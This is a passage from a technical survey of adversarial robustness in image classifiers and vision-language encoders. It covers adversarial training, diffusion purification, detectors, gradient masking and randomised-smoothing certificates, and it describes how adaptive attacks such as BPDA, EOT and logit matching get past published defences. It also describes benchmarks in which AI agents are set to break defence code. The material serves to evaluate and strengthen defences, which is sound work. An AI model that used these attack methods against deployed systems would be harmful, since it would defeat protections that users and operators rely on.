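Adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which the network's accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while its accuracy on attacked new images peaks partway through training and then declines. A common remedy is to attack a set of held-out images after each pass through the training data and keep the weights that classify them most accurately. Accuracy on unattacked held-out images is a poor guide for choosing the weights, because it can still be improving after accuracy on attacked ones has begun to fall.

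More training images help more. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers generate extra ones with diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Wu and colleagues trained the same network with different shares of generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
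| none | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| all | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Generated images improved both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points, far more than any choice of β did. A shortage of data can therefore explain much of the seemingly unavoidable trade-off between the two. The network was a vision transformer, which needs a lot of data, so the gain may be smaller for other types of network.

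Larger models help because a robust classifier has to assign the same label across a whole neighbourhood of each image, which takes a more complicated boundary. But model size and training data have to grow together. Wang and colleagues gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy by moving from a large network to a huge one on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million training images, compared with 2.2 points on a collection ten times as big.

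Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this relationship on CIFAR-10 with the formula

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but nothing removes E, which depends on the quality of the generated images. The formula showed that earlier teams had used models too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.6 percent robust accuracy with the same training computation that had given a network of 267 million weights 70.7 percent.

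### Progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

All the robust accuracy figures below come from AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Zekai Wang and colleagues trained the 2023 model on 50 million generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million.

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
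| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8 | 75.0 |

The 2024 model still led the RobustBench ranking in April 2026, and Bunzel found in July that the ranking had no entry newer than 2024. The model by Wu and colleagues is not listed. They claim an improvement of 3.9 points over a 2023 model, but their lead over Bartoldson and colleagues is only 1.3 points.

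Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.3 percent accuracy under attack. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack adapted to that step reduces its accuracy to 73.1 percent, slightly below that of the network without the filter, and RobustBench ranks MeanSparse by the lower figure.

ImageNet has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, and its standard budget is half as large, so its figures do not belong on the same scale:

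| ImageNet, 4/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, 2020 | 64.0 | 35.0 |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 73.8 | 47.6 |
| Swin-L from *MIMIR*, 2023 | 78.6 | 59.7 |
| AdvXL, 2024 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The Swin-L network from *MIMIR* (2023) led RobustBench's ImageNet list in February 2026. AdvXL, the one-billion-weight model by Wang and colleagues, scores 11 points higher but is not on the list. They trained it on more than a billion captioned web images, using about twelve times the computation of the previous best model. Most research still uses smaller networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, took its Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L models from RobustBench in November 2026.

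More computation seems unlikely to close the remaining gap. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, and that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best model needed more than 10^21 operations, so the prediction extrapolates their formula across nearly nine orders of magnitude. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but relying on computation alone would be impractical even if the estimate were much too high.

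Some of the model's remaining errors may be on attacked images that no longer clearly show the original object. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. They were right on about 64 percent of them, and did about 25 points better on the clean versions. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Excluding these raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

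The three researchers were a small panel, and not a very independent one, because they were judging images that had fooled their own model. Still, a perturbation of 8/255 can evidently change what a 32 × 32 pixel image shows, so no model should score 100 percent on such a test. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, also doubt that results on such small images carry over to larger ones.

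### Attacks that the training did not include

Adversarial training doesn't directly train a model to resist perturbations beyond the training budget. Suppose the linear chart model has a margin of 3 after training at one brightness level, and each level moves the score by 2.57. A one-level perturbation leaves a margin of 0.43, so the chart keeps its label, but a two-level perturbation moves the score by 5.14, which is enough to change the label.

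Deep networks usually degrade more gradually, but one recent result looks much better. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trained a model's prompts at 1/255 and reports 68.9 percent robust accuracy at 4/255 on photographs of pet breeds. It tested the model against only the two Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack, so hidden gradients could have inflated the figure. Square Attack would be a useful check because it doesn't use gradients.

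Robustness to changes measured in one norm carries over only partly to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL against L-infinity changes and also tested it with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. The L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, so a budget of 75 could turn 25 pixels from black to white.

| ImageNet robust accuracy (%) | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
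| Swin-B, 2023 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| AdvXL, 2024 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

Scale helped with all three norms, but AdvXL still fails on more than half of the images when the attacker can concentrate the change. A model can be trained against several norms at once, but this can lower its accuracy on clean images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture. The one trained for L1 robustness classified 87.1 percent of clean images correctly, while the one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks classified 81.7 percent correctly. The second network's training method is also older, which may explain some of the gap.

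Visible changes differ more from the attacks used in training, and the results vary. The coloured strokes of Gupta and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 on every image, even though it had been adversarially trained at 4/255. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but it can hurt accuracy in fog. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4 percent of pictures in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Fog mainly lowers contrast, as fading does on a printed chart, so it is worth testing models that read old scans separately for low contrast.

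### Image encoders in vision-language models

Robust training of a vision-language model often changes only the image encoder. The method called FARE minimises

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a fixed copy of the original. It needs no labels. Since clean images should keep roughly their old embeddings, the language model can stay as it is. TeCoA instead uses labelled pictures and trains the encoder to match each attacked picture with the right caption.

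The GQA tests by Banerjee and Saifuddin, which attacked only the encoder at 4/255, roughly show the gains and losses. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with ordinary LLaVA-1.5.

| Change in points | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Relation, clean | Relation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | −11.1 | +3.4 | −10.8 | +9.1 |
| FARE | −6.9 | +6.9 | −7.1 | +11.9 |
| SLADE | −0.1 | +6.6 | +0.1 | +12.3 |

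On object questions, TeCoA would give more correct answers overall than a model without this training only if an attacker had altered more than three quarters of the images. For FARE, the threshold is one half. Either could be worth using at a much lower share of altered images if a single forged answer does more harm than several ordinary errors. SLADE appears to lose almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The gains of all three may shrink under an attack on the whole model, which none of these figures cover.

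*Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training twice, once when the CLIP encoder first learns from captioned images and again when LLaVA learns to follow instructions about images. This lets the language model adapt to attacked images too, but it requires repeating the most compute-intensive stages of training instead of adjusting a finished encoder.

### Choosing a method for a small chart model

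Unlike the CIFAR-10 researchers, a team that trains its own chart classifier can use drawing software to produce as many correctly labelled charts as it needs. Drawing new charts for every batch, with varied fonts, colours and line widths, largely avoids robust overfitting, although the network will still learn only the styles that the software draws.

PGD training with three to ten steps is a sensible start, since the extra computation is manageable for a small network. If ordinary training takes two hours, ten-step training would take about 18. *EasyRobust* (2025) provides code, standard settings and robust pretrained networks for ImageNet. A team that has to start from an ordinary pretrained network could try the method in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), which schedules the perturbation budget over the course of training. Budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 seem more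 useful to try first than 8/255, because larger budgets tend to reduce clean accuracy more.

At least one published study, the candlestick study of 2020, tested retraining on perturbed examples for financial charts, though not for drawn ones. The retraining made the attack only slightly less successful. That attack changed price data at random, so the result is weak evidence of how PGD training would affect a network that reads pixels.

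The team should train an ordinary network on the same charts for comparison and report the clean accuracy of both. For a two-class classifier, PGD with a margin loss and Square Attack can replace the standard AutoAttack. The tests should include perturbations at twice the training budget, perturbations under an L2 budget, faded and blurred charts, and charts redrawn from slightly altered data. The redrawn charts matter most if outsiders can influence the data, because a small price change can alter some pixels by far more than the training budget.

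## Cleaning the input, and checking that a defence works

A team that uses someone else's model often cannot retrain it. The team can still alter each image before classifying it, to try to destroy any perturbation, or reject images that look suspicious. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. Most looked strong in their first tests but failed once attackers took them into account.

### Simple transformations

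JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave, which deletes many faint, fine patterns. Blurring or shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Random transformations leave the attacker unsure which version of the image the classifier will receive. One defence from 2018 enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it to 331 at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position.

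A light Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of one pixel, cuts random noise of plus or minus 8 brightness levels to about 2.3. But it also reduces the contrast of a one-pixel black line on a white chart to 40 percent of its original value, and that of a one-pixel decimal point to 16 percent. An attacker who knows about the blur can use a smooth perturbation, which passes through it almost unchanged.

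### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a more powerful cleaner called DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The classifier stays as it is. DiffPure has three stages:

1. Add noise to the image x, using x_t = √a × x + √(1 − a) × z. Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows.
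2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise in x_t and remove part of it. Repeat until t is back to zero.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs the first 100 steps of a process that normally has 1,000. With the usual noise schedule, a is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel value by only 8 levels.

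Across the whole image, though, the noise does not fully hide the perturbation. If all 3,072 values change by 8 levels, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 443 levels, or 420 after the first stage shrinks it. That is ten times the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. The small changes add up as they do in a linear classifier, so the perturbation can still reach the diffusion model in the noisy image.

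More noise would hide the perturbation better, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that too much noise also removes the image's content. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that adding more noise on CIFAR-10 kept raising robust accuracy and lowering clean accuracy. Their method trains the diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image back into the clean one. Its robust accuracy was an average of 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, at a similar clean accuracy.

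Purification is slow because each image normally needs 100 passes through the diffusion model. Li and colleagues found that a sampler called DDIM, which adds no noise while denoising, needs only one. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5 to 91.8 percent, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41 percent.

### What cleaning can cost on a chart

Cleaning an image can remove a few pixels without hiding the subject of a photograph, but in a chart those pixels may be a minus sign. Shrinking a 1,000-pixel-wide chart to 224 pixels turns a one-pixel black line light grey, about 57 levels darker than the background. JPEG compression keeps strong edges but leaves faint ripples around them. Many encoders also store colour at half the resolution, which can blur thin lines that differ only in colour.

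A diffusion purifier carries a different risk, which is that it can erase or change small details. Suppose a gridline is 25 levels darker than the white background. DiffPure's noise hides it at any single pixel, but the line runs for hundreds of pixels, so the model still has enough evidence to restore it. A tick mark of four pixels in the same grey leaves very little evidence, so the model fills in whatever its training makes likely. A model trained on photographs could erase the mark. It could also turn a small 3 into a clean-looking 8, which a reader would have no reason to doubt.

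*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) supports part of this. Blurring and JPEG largely preserved the structure of clean images, while diffusion purifiers made stronger structured changes to them. The closest accuracy figures for charts come from the damage tests by Moured and colleagues, but those tests used blur as damage rather than as a defence, so they only suggest what heavy cleaning might do. A tester can measure the effect of cleaning on accuracy directly by cleaning unattacked charts, asking the usual questions, and separately scoring those that depend on small labels or thin lines.

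### Rejecting suspicious images

A detector checks an image without changing it, and rejects it if it looks attacked. The detectors here judge one image at a time, unlike defences that look for a series of similar queries.

False alarms limit a detector's practical use even before anyone attacks the detector itself. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of clean images. Out of 100,000 images, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 92 percent of its alarms are wrong.

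*The Odds are Odd* (2019) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change, since clean images should tolerate noise better than adversarial ones. Suppose the top class on a clean chart leads by 6 without noise and by 5.5 on average with it. Two kinds of attack produce images that change enough to notice. PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead after the label has flipped, so that lead might be 20 without noise and 8 with it. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label back.

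Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past the detector by giving the attacked image ordinary logits, perturbing it until its logits matched those of a clean image of another class. The paper that introduced the detector had claimed a detection rate of 71.4 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Matching the logits reduced this to 17 percent, or 10 percent for a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the attack over the detector's noise, the detector caught none of the attacked images, so it flagged them less often than clean ones.

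### Gradient masking

Many failed defences got good results because of gradient masking, which hides useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, and a remedy for each.

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a multiple of 32. Raising a pixel from 106 to 107 changes nothing, because both become 96, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the image through the rounding but compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the gradient points upwards, the attack raises the pixel from 106 to 114, which rounds to 128, so the defence turns a change of 8 levels into one of 32.

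Other defences are randomised, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). A third group of defences runs a long loop of calculations, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the loop. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

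The signs of gradient masking are mostly those of any failed white-box run, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget to check whether random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. These signs can show that a test failed, but their absence proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although some defences with masked gradients do not show them.

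### The re-examinations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The team broke six of those completely and one partly. Four of the seven show the range of ideas:

| Defence | Images | Claimed robust accuracy (%) | Under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, cropping and other transformations (best version) | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
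| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |

The paper that introduced random resizing had called an attack over all its combinations "computationally impossible". EOT needed only an average over a random sample of them.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Its published results contained a warning, because the white-box attack left 80 percent accuracy while images transferred from a different model left only 67 percent. The final accuracy of 30 percent was also well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

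The two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their claimed accuracy.

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its inventors. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general, but it shows that peer review and an adaptive attack by the inventors were not enough to establish that a defence worked. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

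One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradients. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer, the top 10 percent in the version tested, and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss stays nearly flat and then jumps. The gradient describes only the flat part. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

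The original tests used 20 to 40 gradient steps without restarts, and the only black-box attack was a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated without reliably increasing. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step to smooth out these fluctuations. After 100 steps of this, robust accuracy was 0.16 percent. The attack needs about two million gradient computations per image, but a defence that only slows an attack is weak, since the attacker may need just one image. The k-winners layers also made adversarial training less effective than it would have been alone.

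### Diffusion purification, measured again

Diffusion purifiers are harder to test because they are random and run the image through a network many times. Computing an exact gradient the obvious way means storing every intermediate calculation, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used an approximation and reported about 71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Li and colleagues compared that figure with the results of other attacks on DiffPure:

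| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as if it did nothing | 81.4 |
| Original evaluation, 2022 | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.1 |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 random runs per step | 45.8 |
| The same with 40 runs per step | 45.6 |
| The same with 400 steps | 46.2 |

BPDA works badly against a diffusion purifier because it computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing, and the purifier changes the image too much for that approximation to be fair. It broke JPEG compression easily because JPEG changes the image little enough for the approximation to hold.

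The attack computes the exact gradients with gradient checkpointing. It saves only the image after each denoising step and recalculates the rest of that step when computing the gradient, which uses less memory but more computation. With 200 attack steps, 20 runs and 100 denoising steps per run, attacking one image takes 400,000 denoising steps. Doubling the number of runs or attack steps made no real difference, which is some evidence that the attack had converged.

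Du, Hill and Cai (2026) reached a similar figure with their own attack in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They also showed how much the measured accuracy of a random defence depends on the scoring method. With one purification per image, clean accuracy was 89.0 percent and robust accuracy was 45.7 percent. Averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications raised clean accuracy to 93.3 percent and lowered robust accuracy to 42.8 percent, because it removes chance errors on clean images and chance correct classifications of attacked ones.

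Randomness can also exaggerate an attack's success. Tramèr and colleagues found a random defence that misread an unaltered handwritten digit 5 to 10 percent of the time. At a 5 percent error rate, submitting the same clean digit 100 times gives a 99.4 percent chance of at least one error. An attack that checks the label at every step and stops at the first error will count some of these random errors as successes. The reported robust accuracy of diffusion purifiers under one earlier attack was 46.9 percent. Du and colleagues ran that attack, scored the saved images over 50 purifications, and got 61.6 percent.

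The same problem may affect the lowest figure for a diffusion purifier, an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1 percent after 100 steps of PGD. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this figure from a test on 64 images, and notes that the purifier's randomness can cause errors on images the model otherwise gets right.

Robust accuracy in the mid-40s is far better than the zero of an undefended network. It is about what Mądry and colleagues achieved with adversarial training in 2017, but well below the 73.7 percent of the best model from 2024. Purification still has two advantages, since it does not require retraining the classifier and is not tied to one kind of perturbation. Li and colleagues found that their purifier resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than adversarially trained models did.

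*AMRM-Pure* (2026) says that AutoAttack, a standard tool, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, and uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 runs instead. If a new purifier has only an AutoAttack score, its true robustness is probably lower.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan got more attention than most because it seemed to work without adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100. As visual evidence of robustness, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted the label "cat" produced something like a cat, which often happens with robust models.

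Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, suspected the rule that combines the layers. It rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest value for each class, which gives an attacker very uneven gradients. They first tested the original attack by retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found the example only 60 percent of the time, so it cannot establish that a model is robust.

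They then built a stronger attack in stages. The 72 percent model was not public, so they trained their own with the released code:

| Attack at 8/255, robust accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average over the defence's randomness as well (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
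| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9 | 13.6 |

None of the techniques was new. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation with a plain average instead of the combining rule. Each figure is based on only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 62 to 11 percent is far larger than that.

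The first version of this critique contained its own error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied its perturbation budget to the previous stage's output instead of the clean image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug. In the corrected PGD attack, one program saves the finished images and a separate one checks them against the original defence, a precaution that adds little work to any test.

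### Setting AI agents to break defences

Software might be able to break defences if doing so mostly means applying known techniques carefully. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this. An AI agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defended model. It includes 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a course on testing robustness. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

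The agents work in four stages: run the model, make its gradients computable, try a one-step attack, and extend it to many steps. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running, obtained gradients for 22, made the one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary software work. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

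The conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores:

| Defences broken (%) | Simplified code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, since the agent may never have got the code to run. A perfect score on the benchmark may also be impossible, because some defences are actually robust. DiffPure, with 90.5 percent clean accuracy and 45.8 percent robust accuracy, would narrowly avoid counting as broken under the benchmark's definition, even against the exact-gradient attack.

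These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had devised attacks that beat more than 30 earlier methods, though these targeted language models rather than image defences. A team with its own defence can ask a current agent to break it as a cheap extra test. The 2025 runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

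### Judging a reported defence

A supplier might report that its cleaning step keeps accuracy at 65 percent under attack. The following checks, based largely on the advice of Athalye and colleagues, show how reliable that figure is.

1. Find the threat model. A testable claim gives the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, for example "65 percent at 8/255 in L-infinity, with full access to the classifier and the cleaner". If the attacker did not know about the cleaner, the result applies only while it stays secret.
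2. Look for an adaptive attack on the whole system. The supplier should have built it after the defence was final, and included the cleaner, any detector and the classifier. Attacking the bare classifier and then cleaning the images is not adaptive. If there is a detector, an attack succeeds only when the label is wrong and the detector accepts the image.
3. Check the result with an unlimited budget. If accuracy levels off at 30 percent instead of falling to zero, the attack is failing and the 65 percent means little.
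4. Look for several types of attack. A good set has a white-box attack with exact gradients, one that uses BPDA or EOT where the defence needs it, and a black-box attack such as Square Attack. For a random defence, the report should give the number of runs behind each label.
5. Run the released code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 211 varied defence papers that had public code and could get only 46 of them working, most of the failures being due to outdated libraries or missing instructions. If the code does run, score the saved images with a separate program. If the supplier later changes the defence, the adaptive attack has to change too.

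## Certifying that no small change can alter the label

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had survived their inventors' own tests. A certificate rules this out for a single image by proving that no perturbation within a stated radius changes its label.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and can certify at a chosen radius. *LiST* (2026) notes that it can never exceed the true robust accuracy, which can never exceed the accuracy measured under attack. Suppose a chart classifier keeps 70 percent accuracy under a strong attack and has a certified accuracy of 45 percent. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The 25 percent of charts that withstood the attack but have no certificate reflect either an attack that was too weak or a proof method that was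 too loose.

Programs called complete verifiers can determine in every case whether a small change can alter the label, but the time they need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Practical methods usually compute a radius within which no change can alter the label, though the largest such radius is often bigger.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to certify almost any classifier by making it vote. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B, the vote cannot change within the L2 radius

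R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The probabilities of the other labels add up to at most 1 − p_A, so p_B can always be set to 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and shifting the image shifts the whole cloud. The effect on the vote depends on where the misclassified points lie, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst arrangement puts them all beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If 90 percent of the cloud is on the correct side, that boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. Any shorter shift leaves more than half the cloud on the correct side, so the correct label keeps its majority. A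 classifier with this flat boundary could exist, so the vote alone can never justify a larger radius.

The linear chart model has a flat decision boundary. Noise of 0.25 moves its score by about 0.64 (one standard deviation), so a chart with a score of 1.5 keeps its label in 99 percent of noisy copies. The formula gives a radius of 0.59, which is exactly the chart's L2 distance from the boundary.

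The proof holds for any classifier, including very large ones and ones that answer partly at random. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same bound to models that answer in text. A tester would first have to sort the answers into fixed classes, such as "rising" and "falling".

### A certificate for one chart

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it from samples. For a 256 × 256 greyscale chart and noise of 0.25, it might go like this:

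1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, here "rising".
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for "rising", say 90,300. Reusing the first batch would bias the count, because "rising" was chosen for doing well in it.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. Here it is 0.90. If it were 0.5 or less, the procedure would abstain.
4. Multiply: 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

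No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can change the smoothed classifier's label. Changing every pixel by one brightness level has an L2 norm of 256/255, about three times the certified limit. A change spread evenly across the chart is certified only up to a third of a level per pixel, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store. The certificate covers one-level changes to about 6,700 pixels, a tenth of the chart, but not turning one white pixel black, which has an L2 norm of 1.

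Even a unanimous vote would not be enough. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 very slowly:

| Noisy copies, all "rising" | Lower bound on p_A | L2 radius with noise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 1.09 |

Certifying the label against the one-level change would take about 233,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label. Doubling the noise to 0.5 would lower the required bound to 97.8 percent, but noise of 128 brightness levels can easily hide a thin line or a small digit.

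The difficulty arises because the L2 norm of the largest change that an L-infinity budget permits grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Certifying a budget of 8/255 on this chart would need an L2 radius of 8.03. A tester can convert a certified L2 radius to an L-infinity budget by dividing it by the square root of the number of pixel values.

Higher resolution allows a larger certified L2 radius, but not a larger certified change per pixel. The radius can grow because neighbouring pixels average out noise, so a larger image can tolerate more of it. If doubling the resolution in each dimension doubles the tolerable noise, and with it the radius, it also doubles the L2 norm of changing every pixel by one level. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify perturbation regions of other shapes with other kinds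 of noise.

### What the votes cost

In the 2019 experiments, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a separate network to predict the vote instead.

Predicting a label takes much less computation than certifying it. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4 percent with 1,000 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different label, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, but it doesn't rule out an abstention. An attacker can therefore cause abstentions deliberately by pushing the vote towards a tie without leaving the certified radius.

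The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a company certifies that classifier but deploys the original network to save computation, the certificate doesn't cover the system its customers use.

Noise also lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet in 2019, clean accuracy was 67 percent with noise of 0.25, 57 percent with 0.5 and 44 percent with 1.0.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) also object that a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated. In the chart example, reducing the chance to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shrinks the radius only from 0.320 to 0.318. For a unanimous vote, the radius shrinks from 0.95 to 0.91.

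### Putting a denoiser in front

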